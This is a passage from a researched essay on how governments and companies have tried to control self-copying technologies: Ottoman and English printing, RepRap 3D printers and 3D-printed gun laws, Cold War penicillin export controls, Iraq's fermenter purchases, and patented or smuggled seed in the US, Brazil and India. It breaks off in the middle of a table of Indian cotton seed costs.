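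Coşgel and colleagues explain the delay by printing's effect on the sultan's income. In their model, a ruler's revenue is the economy's output multiplied by the share the ruler can collect, which depends partly on whether people accept the ruler as legitimate. Suppose output is 100 and the sultan collects 20%. If free printing doubled output but reduced the share to 8%, revenue would fall from 20 to 16, and the sultan would do better to ban it. If allowing only some printing raised output to 130 and reduced the share to 18%, revenue would rise to 23.4, so the sultan would allow that much and forbid the rest.

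Religious scholars gave the sultan much of this legitimacy, and their authority rested on teaching texts in person. Cheap books in Arabic script would have weakened them, while books in Hebrew or Armenian would not. Printing threatened European rulers less because they already depended less on the Church. European rulers who suppressed printing also risked losing printers to rival states. By the eighteenth century the scholars had lost prestige and the sultan relied more on local notables, so printing was less of a threat.

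Unlike the older idea that the Ottomans disliked new technology, this account is consistent with their adopting firearms within decades. It is harder to show that legitimacy was the reason they didn't print. The Italian soldier and scholar Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who knew the empire well in the late seventeenth century, wrote that the Turks wanted to protect the incomes of copyists, of whom he counted 90,000 in Constantinople.

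Historians also dispute whether there was ever a ban. Many books state that Bayezid II forbade printing in the 1480s and that Selim I renewed the order in 1515. The historian Kathryn Schwartz looked for evidence of these orders and published her findings in a 2017 article. Blair (2023) summarises it in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. Schwartz traced the story to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, an unreliable writer who knew no Arabic and cited no evidence. She found only two early decrees by sultans about printing. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold printed books in Arabic, and the other was Müteferrika's permit.

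In the blog post *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009, later updated to discuss Schwartz's article), Pearse accepts that the early decrees may never have existed but thinks printing was banned in practice. Nicolas de Nicolay, a sixteenth-century French traveller, reported that Jewish printers in Turkey were not allowed to print Turkish or Arabic. Coşgel and colleagues also doubt the early decrees, but they think the 1727 permit's promise that printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden" implies that a restriction was ending.

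In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz objects that asking why the Ottomans didn't print treats the European experience as the norm. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) complicates the question further with a set of tax receipts in Arabic script, printed from carved blocks in the 1690s. Either the government ordered them or forgers made them, possibly in one of Istanbul's Jewish or Armenian presses.

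Few books were printed after Müteferrika received permission, which could mean either that demand was weak or that the remaining restrictions held printing back. He printed only seventeen books before his death in the 1740s, and sixteen more appeared by 1800. His permit gave him exclusive rights and excluded religious works, which might have sold best. The government lifted the ban on Islamic subjects in 1802 and founded an official newspaper press in 1831. Over the next decade, six new presses opened and published 278 books.

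On either reading, Istanbul had the presses, the casting skills and the trained workers, but these were not enough to spread Arabic-script printing. A Hebrew printer who wanted to print Turkish would have needed new punches or imported type. These were expensive, but Italian printers had managed to pay for them.

### Reproduction or political collapse

The timing of the growth in English printing suggests that the controls failed mainly because of political collapse, rather than because the trade could multiply type and train printers. On the known figures, the number of printing houses did not rise well above the limit while Star Chamber was enforcing it. The large increase came after Parliament abolished the court in 1641, and had little to do with how founders made type.

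Reproduction helps explain why the recovery was so quick. The trade had long trained more printers than it had room for. In 1613, 54 journeymen complained that some masters kept two or three times the permitted number of apprentices. The authorities had limited shops more effectively than training, which left a reserve of people who could open new shops as soon as the risk fell. Carpenters and smiths could build the presses, and a founder with a set of matrices could supply several shops with type.

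Printers' ability to copy type and train other printers may also have contributed to the flow of books into England from abroad, because the Dutch printing industry that English censors faced was descended from the workshops of Mainz. But English law would not have applied to a press in Amsterdam even if its owner had bought every part of it.

Illegal printing may have played some part in the politics that led to Star Chamber's abolition, because cases like Alexander Leighton's helped to make the court hated. Harvey notes that when the court had Leighton mutilated in 1630 for a book attacking the bishops, the crowd was struck more by the severity of the punishment than by the crime.

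The end of licensing in 1695 is a cleaner test of the law's effect because no civil war accompanied it. Bristol got its printer when the law allowed one, while the way founders cast type stayed much the same and printers had been able to train apprentices all along.

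## Open-source 3D printers: copying part of the machine

Machine builders and type founders copied their equipment because they needed more of it. Adrian Bowyer's team at Bath designed the RepRap printer with copying as its main purpose, and the project published estimates of how fast the printers would multiply. The team also counted the machines, so we can check the estimates.

### How the printer works

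A RepRap builds objects from layers of melted plastic. A motor pushes a plastic thread, or filament, into a heated brass nozzle with a hole half a millimetre wide. Other motors move the nozzle and the plate below it, so that the plastic traces one thin slice of the object and sets. The machine then widens the gap between nozzle and plate and lays down the next slice on top. Software on an ordinary computer divides the digital design into slices and plans the nozzle's path for each.

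Jones and colleagues explain why the team chose this method. A machine that cuts metal needs a heavy cast base to withstand the cutting forces, which a small machine could not easily make for itself. Printing takes very little force. The team ruled out any printing method that needed a laser, because lasers were expensive and a printer was unlikely ever to make one. It ruled out inkjet heads partly for the same reasons and partly because manufacturers discounted the printers, charged a lot for the heads and sometimes added chips to prevent refilling.

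The two remaining existing methods built objects from layers of paper or from filament. The paper method was simple and used a material found everywhere. The team preferred filament because a filament printer could use several materials, which might let it make more of its own parts, and because it seemed possible to build one with garden-shed tools.

The choice of plastic took longer. The first one melted at about 60°C, which made heating easy, but it came out sticky and stringy. The second, ABS, curled as it cooled. Commercial machines prevented this by printing inside an oven, which the team thought impractical at home. A roasting bag filled with hot air from a hair dryer also worked. PLA, a plastic made from plant starch, hardly curled at all. Jones and colleagues point out that an owner could make it at home from a small starch crop, though one step is difficult.

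Bowyer's team left assembly to people, who play the part of the bees in Butler's comparison, because machines can make accurate parts again and again but are bad at manual tasks that a small child finds easy. The team also gave the design away, because any fee would discourage copying. The licence let anyone build, change or sell the printer, but anyone who released an improved version had to publish its design on the same terms.

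### What it prints and what it can't

The printer makes the plastic brackets that hold its steel frame together, along with gears and parts of the filament feeder. It can't make the steel rods, motors, electronics, belts, bearings or nozzle. A hardware shop sold nearly everything except the motors and electronics, and an old computer could provide the power supply.

The machine made 48% of its own parts by count, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners were 73% of all the parts, so including them reduces the figure to 13%. Some owners replaced the ball bearings with plain bearings, which raised the 48% figure to 57%.

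Jones and colleagues don't give closure by weight or value, but we can estimate both. The second version of the printer, Mendel, weighed 7 kilograms and had 1,110 millilitres of printed parts. If these were solid PLA, they would weigh about 1.4 kilograms, or 20% of the machine. The true share is lower because printed parts usually contain some air.

According to a column on the hobbyist website Hackaday, written about ten years into the project, a home-built RepRap cost around $500 and an imported set of its plastic parts cost $10 to $20. At those prices, the parts a printer could make for itself accounted for 2 to 4% of its value. The same kind of set had cost about $120 four years earlier, so closure by value fell even though the machine could still print the parts.

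The first copy was also incomplete, because the "grandchild" was a single part, a belt tensioner. A commercial printer had made the plastic parts of the parent machine. The parent then printed the parts for a child, except for the tensioner, which the child printed for itself in about 20 minutes on 29 May 2008. Later, Wade Bortz in Canada printed a complete set of parts and sold it for a case of beer to two builders in Toronto whom he did not know.

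The child printer worked as well as its parent. Like a lathe, a RepRap has adjusting screws, so its builder can correct errors instead of passing them on to the next printer. The builder must first measure the errors, usually with digital callipers, which the printer also can't make.

### Projected and actual growth

Bowyer used plastic combs to illustrate the promise of copying. A moulding machine makes 10,000 combs an hour, or 240,000 a day. If a RepRap makes one comb and one copy of itself each day, and every copy does the same, after 18 days there are 2^18, or 262,144, printers, which together make more combs a day than the moulding machine.

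For a slower case, the project's wiki page *Doubling time* estimates that a Mendel can print a set of its own parts in 36 hours and that a new generation would take a week, including assembly and adjustment. After 33 weeks, one machine would have become about 8.6 billion (2^33), more than the number of people on Earth. The page calls its estimates very rough and assumes that enough people want printers and can get the motors, materials and energy.

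The estimate of printing time was somewhat optimistic. Jones and colleagues give a rate of 19 millilitres of finished object an hour, so printing Mendel's 1,110 millilitres would take 58 hours. That would still leave most of the week for assembly, so printing speed did not rule out weekly doubling.

The team's counts were far lower than the projection. Jones and colleagues report that four RepRaps existed at the start of 2008 and estimate that there were about 4,500 machines two and a half years later. An earlier draft of the same paper gives about 2,500 after a year and a half. If both counts run from the same date, the doubling time over the last of those years was

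12 × ln 2 / ln(4,500 / 2,500) ≈ 14 months

The table compares this with the earlier growth and with a later estimate for 3D printers of every type. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, a trade group, gave the later figures to the Associated Press (Lieb 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*).

| Period | Machines | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2008 to mid-2009 | 4 to 2,500 | 2 months |
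| Mid-2009 to mid-2010 | 2,500 to 4,500 | 14 months |
| 2012 to 2026, all 3D printers | 30,000 to 3 million | 25 months |

Four machines doubling every week from the start of 2008 would have outnumbered people by August of that year.

The estimated doubling time of 14 months depends heavily on how many machines existed in mid-2009. It falls to 10 months if the true number was 2,000 and rises to about 20 if it was 3,000. Sales of electronics kits prove only that at least 3,000 machines existed in 2010, and the team added an allowance for people who made their own electronics.

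The counts also include machines that no RepRap had made. Many builders had the parts printed on commercial machines. Others built or bought a "RepStrap", a printer that could make parts for a RepRap but not many of its own. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of the 4,500 machines were of each kind. The very fast growth up to 2009 can't be evidence of fast reproduction, since much of it may have come from laser cutters and commercial printers.

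Decker's figures are round numbers that include industrial machines. The later figure is probably too low, because the large Chinese makers sell millions of consumer printers.

### Why few owners copied their printers

Hackaday's column argues that almost nobody used a RepRap to make another because doing so took the owner's time, which the projections had left out. Printers needed constant attention, and owners who had one working wanted to print other things, or better parts for the printer they had. The column accepts Bowyer's prediction that competition would push the price of printed parts down towards the cost of the plastic, but adds that nobody would earn anything by printing them at that price.

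Factories could produce a whole printer for less than a hobbyist would spend on the motors, rods and electronics alone. Buyers with more money also paid $1,200 to $2,500 for printers that could not copy themselves, because these machines needed little adjustment.

The column is one enthusiast's opinion, and a commenter who appears to be its author admits to knowing of no good survey of owners. One reader replied that most of their own printing had gone into making about a dozen printers, but that they had stopped seeing any economic point in it once prices fell.

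Prusa Research, a Czech company founded by the RepRap developer Josef Prusa, is the best-known exception. It has used hundreds of its own printers to make plastic parts for the printers it sells. The printers do copy part of themselves, but in a factory where paid staff keep them running. Printing also lets a company that often improves its design make a new bracket the same day, whereas moulding one would require a new mould. The company still buys its motors and electronics. Its main competitors, Chinese firms such as Creality and Bambu Lab, took most of the consumer market with conventional mass production.

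### Patents, designs and factories

Many accounts attribute the boom in cheap printers to the expiry of a patent. Scott Crump of the American company Stratasys applied for the main patent on filament printing in 1989. American patents of that period could last 20 years from the application, so this one expired in 2009. Stratasys had also trademarked the usual name for the process, "fused deposition modelling", so the RepRap team coined "fused-filament fabrication" as a name anyone could use.

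The timing fits only loosely. The team built its first printer in 2007 and copied it in 2008, while the patent was still in force. MakerBot, a New York company co-founded by the RepRap member Zach Smith, began selling printers several months before the patent expired. Growth in the team's counts slowed in the year of the expiry. But a large manufacturer has more to fear from a patent suit than a hobbyist does, and would need time to design a product and equip a factory. The expiry may therefore have mattered more to later mass production than to hobbyists.

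Shared designs better explain why there was a cheap printer to manufacture. When Jones and colleagues wrote, the cheapest proprietary printer cost about $9,900, while the materials for a Mendel cost €350. A new company could start from the RepRap design, its software and the improvements made by thousands of users. MakerBot did this, but in 2012 it stopped publishing the full designs of its new printers, and Stratasys bought it the following year.

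The design could also spread without a printer. Father and son Bruce and Nick Wattendorf built a working machine with parts cut from wood. Hackaday's column describes how later designers stopped trying to print as many parts as possible and bought aluminium frames and other factory parts, which made the printers easier to adjust. They copied and altered the design but cared less and less whether the machine could copy itself. In von Neumann's terms, people duplicated the instructions far more often than they used the builder.

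Even so, the printer's ability to make its own parts probably helped at the start. A reader who built a printer about eight years before the column recalled that buying a set of plastic parts then meant having it printed professionally for over $1,000. Once enough owners had printers, a set cost about $120, which made the early machines affordable for hobbyists. Factory production later made this copying unnecessary.

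### Controls on gun files

The patent limited who could sell one kind of printer, but no government made a serious attempt to stop 3D printers from spreading. Governments have mostly worried about what people print, especially guns. A home-made gun without a serial number, often called a "ghost gun", is hard for police to trace, and its maker doesn't have to pass a background check.

The first dispute was about design files for a printed pistol, which a Texas company called Defense Distributed had published online. In May 2013 the US State Department told the company to take them down because publishing them might break arms export rules. By then people had downloaded many copies, and other websites kept hosting them. The company sued, and the federal government settled in 2018.

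In 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop, and the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed argued that the law violated its right to free speech, but a federal appeals court ruled against the company on 12 February 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause, 2026).

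The ruling leaves open whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that code can be protected, but found that the company had not given enough facts to show that its own code expressed anything. The court refused in April to rehear the case, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). Defense Distributed has since asked the Supreme Court to take it, but even a win there might only send the case back to a lower court, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

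By June 2026, eleven states generally banned 3D-printed guns and six more required serial numbers on them, according to figures from the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, quoted by Lieb. News From The States lists six states that tightened their rules on printed or untraceable guns in 2026: Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington. But at least one court has loosened federal rules. Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* reports that the judge relied partly on the American tradition of making guns at home.

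### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York and California have gone further and passed laws that would require new printers to compare every design with known gun parts and reject close matches, though neither requirement is in force.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| Who develops the standard | A working group of experts | ASTM International, a private standards body |
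| Next step | State rules within nine months | State guidance or rules within two years |
| How the requirement could lapse or stall | The group finds it technically unfeasible | ASTM publishes no standard by July 2029 |

In New York, the State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) allows 90 days to convene the group, a year for its recommendations and nine months for the rules. The sales ban in the State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) begins a year after that. If every stage takes the full time allowed, the ban would start around mid-2029.

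Earlier versions of California's law were stricter. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that one draft would have banned sales of printers without the technology from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. The final law drops the fixed date and that crime. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the state no longer has to check, and the ban may never begin. Existing printers are exempt, according to Udinmwen's *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026).

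Other states have held back from regulating the printers themselves. In Washington, a broader bill on printers stalled while a narrower one advanced, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* (2026). Colorado banned printing guns but did not require printers to block them, and Everytown wants legislators to add that requirement.

Supporters say that printers let children and people with criminal convictions get guns that no shop could legally sell them, and that a ban on printing guns is easy to ignore unless printers block them. Lieb reports that police recovered and submitted to federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These figures show a growing problem with home-made guns, but they don't separate printed guns from those assembled from kits or made in other ways. An employee of Physna,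 which develops software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that the technology was ready.

Critics doubt that any software can block gun parts well. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) objects that an object is often a gun part because of its intended use, which its shape doesn't reveal. A strict filter would block harmless pipes, and a loose one would miss altered gun designs. Decker told Lieb that his association supported the two states' legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals would change the designs or print elsewhere.

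The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also fears that manufacturers will use the required software to collect customers' data and lock customers in to the manufacturers' products. It argues that people who commit gun violence nearly always use commercial guns. The National Rifle Association objects that the laws restrict only people who obey them.

New York's 3D printing law would require some lathes to check what their owners are making, because its definition of a 3D printer includes machines that cut material from a digital design. A critic quoted in Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* says that nobody requires this of a lathe, which would still be true of hand-operated ones.

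People can get around these laws by using one printer to make parts for another. Both laws regulate sales, so neither would directly stop someone from printing a set of brackets, buying motors and electronics, and building a printer that runs unrestricted software. Restricting the parts would also be difficult, since Bowyer's team deliberately chose ones that were cheap and widely available. But there are easier ways around the laws, such as using one of the millions of existing printers or buying one in another state. Most people will probably go on buying finished printers, so most new machines would eventually have a working filter, but the people it is meant to stop have the strongest reason to look for a printer without one.

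## Bioreactors and seeds: production equipment that grows

The owner of a RepRap has to bolt each copy together, but the cells in a brewer's tank divide without help. The culture is the only part that copies itself, so a bioreactor's owner still has to buy the tank, the sensors, the growth medium that feeds the cells, and the machines that purify the product.

A culture in a bioreactor multiplies quickly only while someone supplies a big enough tank and enough medium. A government can therefore try to control the culture or the equipment. Seed companies have a third option, which is to sell seeds whose offspring are worse than the original crop.

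### Rebuilding a cell's machinery in a test tube

A living cell can rebuild all its own machinery if it has food. Biologists are trying to get a simpler, cell-free mixture to do the same. Many start from the PURE system, a solution of purified cell parts that makes the proteins encoded in DNA. PURE contains 36 other proteins besides ribosomes, the large structures that assemble proteins. To reproduce, it would have to remake all of these and several other components.

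*PURE makes PURE* (Mottaghi and Maerkl, 2026) summarises the progress so far. In 2020 Lavickova and colleagues got the system to keep regenerating seven of its proteins in a tiny reactor continuously supplied with fresh ingredients. Hagino and colleagues later regenerated 20 proteins for up to 20 cycles, moving some of the old mixture into a new one each time. *Continuous in situ synthesis of a complete set of tRNAs* (2025) adds tRNAs, the small RNA molecules that carry a protein's building blocks to the ribosome.

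Mottaghi and Maerkl made all 36 proteins in a single reaction. They purified the proteins and used them to start a second reaction, which made a fluorescent test protein. For these 36 proteins, closure was complete by count but only 8% by quantity, because the first reaction used 350 micrograms of them and yielded 28 micrograms. If the second reaction also yielded only 8% of what it used, a third would start with less than 1% of the original amount.

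The ribosomes also came from outside, and the researchers did the purification. Ribosome preparations often contain traces of the other proteins, so the system may have run even if some of the 36 didn't work. It hasn't yet passed the NASA team's Fertility Test, which yeast routinely passes in brewing.

### Penicillin and the Cold War

A mould makes penicillin, so a laboratory with a living sample of the mould can grow more. Cozzoli (2025), in *Liaisons dangereuses*, a history based mainly on British and American archives, reports that the head of a Soviet medical institute in Moscow obtained strains from Britain and the United States in 1942. A scientist there later recalled that within months the laboratory had found its own strain, which worked several times better.

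Britain and the United States kept their penicillin research secret until the end of the war because the drug returned wounded soldiers to the front sooner. But Howard Florey, who led the Oxford team that had proved penicillin's value, visited Moscow with an Anglo-American mission in early 1944. He exchanged papers and samples with Soviet scientists and showed doctors how to treat patients. An American member of the mission reported that the Soviet laboratory could produce effective penicillin but had only primitive ways of purifying it.

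The Soviet Union needed industrial experience more than it needed mould. According to Lotysz's *Too new to be good*, American organisations had developed a way to grow the mould in deep tanks, which made cheap penicillin possible by 1945. Nobody had patented the key production techniques, and much of the skill lay in solving problems on the factory floor. The Swedish company Astra started in 1945 with help from Ernst Chain, another member of the Oxford team, but took three years to produce any penicillin. The strains Chain sent from Rome did badly in Sweden until two assistants travelled there and traced the problem to an ingredient in the local growth medium.

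In 1948 Soviet buyers tried to get this experience by buying a working plant from the British company Glaxo, along with a book of instructions and three weeks' training. By May they were about to sign a contract, but the British government persuaded Glaxo not to sell. Officials didn't want to rely on persuasion again, so they looked for a piece of equipment they could control by law.

British officials chose to control the Podbielniak extractor, an American machine that separated penicillin from water and solvents faster and better than other equipment. A Ministry of Supply official admitted that the extractor was not inherently strategic, and that oil refiners were starting to use it too. But it was an outside input that was hard to replace, and because it was also "an identifiable item", Britain could limit the transfer of the latest methods by controlling it. The officials did not expect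 the control to work for long, because Soviet engineers had seen an extractor in Czechoslovakia and could probably build one in a year or two.

Britain and the United States disagreed about what to restrict. Britain let the Oxford scientists share what they knew, and Chain gave the Soviet trade delegation working instructions, drawings and photographs of factories, though nothing secret or patented. The United States ended scientific cooperation and refused Chain a visa in 1949. It had begun requiring export licences for the extractors that January, but by 1950 it was inclined to lift the restrictions because they were hurting the manufacturer and American experts saw little risk that the machines would help to make weapons. Britain objected and got its way. When Chain and other experts appealed to the World Health Organization, the Foreign Office told British delegates to base their opposition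 on patent law and not to mention biological warfare.

Eastern Europe had another source of equipment. In 1946 the UN Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA) offered penicillin plants to Czechoslovakia, Poland, Yugoslavia, Ukraine, Belarus and Italy. The design was already out of date and used a less efficient separator. Lotysz writes in *Think before You Ban* that UNRRA fellowships paid for specialists to train in Canada and that most of the equipment arrived, but that the plants could not start because the United States withheld some key devices.

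Cozzoli thinks only the Italian and Czech plants were ever shipped, but NIAS, a Dutch research institute, states that the Polish and Yugoslav plants also opened eventually. Czechoslovakia certainly succeeded. Its engineers probably improved the UNRRA extractor using what they had learned abroad, and a large new plant near Prague began production in 1949, the year the extractor restrictions took effect. According to a CIA report that Cozzoli cites, the Czechs were making machinery for all the Soviet plants by 1951. Inventing Europe's *The embargo that built an industry* credits the ban for this success, much as some MPs in 1841 blamed Britain's machinery ban for creating foreign machine builders.

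The controls may still have caused some delay. CIA reports describe a chronic shortage of antibiotics in the Soviet Union during the 1950s, and production met domestic demand only at the end of the decade, more than fifteen years after the first strains arrived. But a shortage of extractors can't explain all of this, since France was under no embargo and its state project never produced any penicillin. Experienced people seem to have been scarcer than the mould or the machines. Four small companies in Austria, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark caught up because they already understood fermentation or learned it quickly. The Dutch one, as Burns describes, had worked on penicillin in secret under German occupation.

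### Fermenters and Iraq

Governments returned to controlling biological equipment in the 1980s. After UN investigators found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran–Iraq war, several countries began to license exports of certain chemicals. In 1985 they formed the Australia Group to coordinate their rules, and later that decade its members extended the controls to biological equipment. *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a report by the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, gives this history.

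The Australia Group is an informal forum whose members agree on common lists, while each government decides on its own export licences. Its *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) includes fermenters, which are bioreactors for growing microbes and other cells. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada, members should refuse a licence when they are concerned that a buyer might use the item in a weapons programme. A vaccine maker can therefore still buy a listed machine.

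Iraq ran into these controls in 1988, when it tried to import large fermenters for a secret biological weapons plant and the suppliers could not get export licences. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), Iraq then moved fermenters to the new plant from a veterinary laboratory and another civilian site, and in 1990 it took over a vaccine factory that a foreign company had built years earlier. The equipment was foreign-made, and most of it had been imported for legitimate purposes before the controls existed, so the licensing rules could not affect it.

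Iraq acknowledged that foreign controls had significantly affected its weapons programmes. It also failed to import another type of specialised equipment, and told inspectors that one line of research had stalled as a result. For other goods, it used middlemen, false certificates naming a buyer in a third country, and suppliers in places with weaker rules. The inspectors concluded that licensing had slowed and limited Iraq's purchases without stopping them. They wrote that to be confident about where such goods went, governments would need controls by every possible supplier, a system for reporting sales, and on-site checks.

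After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors also had to account for the cultures. Iraq said it had imported 103 vials and handed over 90 of them unopened. Inspectors could count the unopened vials, but anyone with an opened one could have grown new stocks and spread them around the country. UNMOVIC considered it "virtually impossible" to account for them all. The equipment was also hard to judge, because a fermenter looks the same whatever its owner grows in it. Inspectors who visited the vaccine factory from 1991 onwards thought it was legitimate until Iraq admitted the factory's role in 1995.

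The growth medium revealed more. A culture can multiply without leaving any record, but its owner has to keep buying medium to feed it. Iraq had bought its medium abroad, and a former supplier told the inspectors how much. The inspectors compared these purchases with Iraq's account of how it had used the medium, and under this pressure Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk.

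### Bowman v. Monsanto

A farmer can sell a soybean as food or plant it to grow more soybeans. The American company Monsanto genetically engineered its Roundup Ready soybeans to survive a common weedkiller, and it had customers sign an agreement to plant the seed only once. They could sell the crop, usually to a grain elevator (a business that stores and trades grain), but not replant it, as ABA Journal's *SCOTUS rejects farmer's 'blame the bean' defense and patent exhaustion claim* explains.

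Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, kept to this agreement for the seed he bought under it. From 1999 he also bought ordinary beans from a grain elevator for a second planting each year, and saved seed from that crop to replant, according to Oyez (2012), an archive of Supreme Court cases. Many of the elevator's beans were bound to be Monsanto's type. Schnepf (2003) reported to Congress in *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* that American farmers planned to plant it on 80% of their soybean land that year. Monsanto contacted Bowman in 2006, found its patented trait in the second crop and sued.

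The case depended on patent exhaustion, the rule that a patent holder loses control of an item after selling it. WashU's *Supreme Court decision closes loophole in Monsanto's business model* gives the example of a vacuum cleaner, whose buyer can use it freely but can't build a second one. Bowman argued that this distinction between using and copying fails for soybeans, because the normal way to use one is to plant it, and planting it makes more.

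In May 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Monsanto. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that patent exhaustion covers only the particular item sold, not its reproductions, according to Patent Docs' *Bowman v. Monsanto Co. (2013)* (2013). If buyers could copy freely, a patent would lose most of its value after the first sale. Bowman also argued that the beans had made the copies themselves, since soybeans sprout naturally. In a passage that MG-IP quotes, Kagan found this "blame-the-bean defense" hard to believe because Bowman had controlled the beans' reproduction for eight generations.

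The court limited its ruling to the facts of the case. Kagan wrote that the answer might differ if a product copied itself outside the buyer's control, or if copying were a necessary step in using it for something else. She compared the second situation to one covered by copyright law, which lets the owner of a program copy it if it can't run otherwise. Techdirt's *Monsanto Wins Case Of Seed Patents* predicted that lawyers would still cite the case in disputes over self-replicating software and hardware.

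The ruling gave Monsanto a right to sue but did not make soybeans harder to copy. That right is useful only in a country that recognises the patent and where the company can find the copies. Monsanto did not inquire about Bowman's crop until seven years after he first planted soybeans from a grain elevator.

### Smuggled soybeans in Brazil

Monsanto had no patent on Roundup Ready soybeans in Argentina, and farmers there saved and resold the seed despite a law that required certification. Schnepf reports that they covered about 90% of Argentina's soybean land in 2001. In Brazil, the biosafety commission approved the soybeans in 1998, but a court suspended the approval in 1999 before anyone had planted them legally. Brazilian farmers smuggled seed from Argentina instead.

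Farmers needed to carry only a little seed, as one district shows. In the late 1990s, a group of farmers from Júlio de Castilhos, in the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, brought some Argentine seed home to test. By the 2002–03 season, its descendants and similar seed covered nearly all of the district's 66,000 hectares of soybeans, a local farm leader told Dawn.

We can check whether seed saving alone could have done this. Schnepf assumes that a hectare takes 75 kilograms of seed and yields 2.8 tonnes of beans, enough to plant about 37 hectares. If farmers replanted everything, the area from one hectare's worth of seed would grow as follows:

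| Season | Hectares |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 3 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 52,000 |
| 5 | 1.9 million |

A couple of sacks could therefore have supplied the whole district by the fifth season. The actual spread took about six years, although farmers sold most of each harvest and more seed probably arrived from outside. These soybeans multiplied at roughly the projected rate, unlike the RepRap printers. Copying them took almost no extra work because the farmers already grew soybeans, and the new type cost less to grow.

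In March 2003 Brazil's agriculture ministry estimated that 6 million of the country's 49 million tons of soybeans were genetically modified, according to Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003). Other estimates ran as high as 30%. In Rio Grande do Sul the share was about 80%, even though the state had declared itself free of such crops, according to *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil*. The agriculture and environment ministers disagreed about legalisation, but both accepted that strict enforcement would mean burning crops and imprisoning growers.

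The federal government gave way in stages. In March 2003 it allowed farmers to sell that year's illegal harvest. In September it let them plant their own saved seed, as long as they did not sell it or take it to another state, according to Borges (2004). eFeedLink's *Brazil Soy Farmers Sign Agreement to Plant GMO Soy* (2003) reports that 73,247 farmers had signed the required declaration by December. The Presidency of Brazil's *Law No. 11.105 of March 24, 2005 (Biosafety Law)* (2005) then replaced the temporary measures with general rules for genetically modified organisms.

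Legalisation also helped Monsanto, which had failed to control the seed. Once farmers could admit to growing the soybeans, the company began to collect royalties from those who used copied or smuggled seed, according to ENN's *Order Allows Brazilian Farmers to Produce Genetically Modified Soy*.

### Hybrid seed

A company that sells hybrid seed depends less on courts, because the hybrid's offspring perform worse than the hybrid itself. To make a hybrid, a breeder crosses two inbred lines, each with matching copies of nearly all its genes. The hybrid inherits one copy of each gene from each parent, and the mixture usually makes it more productive than either parent.

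The advantage fades in the next generation. Suppose one parent has two copies of version A of a gene and the other has two copies of version a. Every hybrid plant is then Aa. If the hybrids breed with one another, their offspring are, on average,

¼ AA, ½ Aa and ¼ aa

Only half the offspring have the mixed pair. The same is true of every other gene on which the parents differed, so a field grown from saved seed is uneven and yields less.

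The economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers adopted hybrid maize. Hybrid maize does not breed true, so these farmers had a reason to buy new seed every year. The seed company keeps the two parent lines, much as a type founder might sell type but keep the matrices. Soybeans normally pollinate themselves and breed true, so Monsanto did not have this protection in Brazil.

### Unapproved cotton in India

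Indian cotton is a good test of this built-in control, because most of the unapproved seed there was hybrid. In 2001 officials discovered that farmers in the state of Gujarat were growing an unapproved cotton hybrid from the company Navbharat Seeds. It contained Monsanto's Bt gene, which protects the plant against a major pest. The state government put the planted area at nearly 11,000 acres (about 4,500 hectares), according to the Press Information Bureau (2001). Frontline's *Waking up to GM cotton* reports that the national regulator ordered officials to uproot and burn the crop and destroy the breeding lines.

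The seed spread anyway. In 2002 the government approved the first legal Bt hybrids, from a joint venture between Monsanto and the Indian company Mahyco. *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, 2011) compares the areas planted with legal and illegal seed. The figures for illegal seed are estimates from industry sources and newspapers.

| Year | Approved Bt cotton, million hectares | Unapproved Bt cotton, million hectares |
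|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Farmers could not have done this just by saving seed. Making cotton hybrids requires both parent lines and workers who pollinate each flower by hand, and takes about ten times as much labour as growing ordinary cotton. Many of the people who made the illegal seed had once grown seed under contract for Navbharat. They had the skill, and some had kept or obtained the parent lines. They crossed the line carrying the Bt gene with others to create varieties suited to local conditions.

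Other farmers saved second-generation seed despite its faults. Ramaswami and colleagues surveyed 160 cotton growers in Gujarat in 2004 and found that this seed was planted on about 20% of the cotton area.

| Type of seed | Seed cost, rupees per acre | Yield, kilograms per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hybrid | 609 | 653 |
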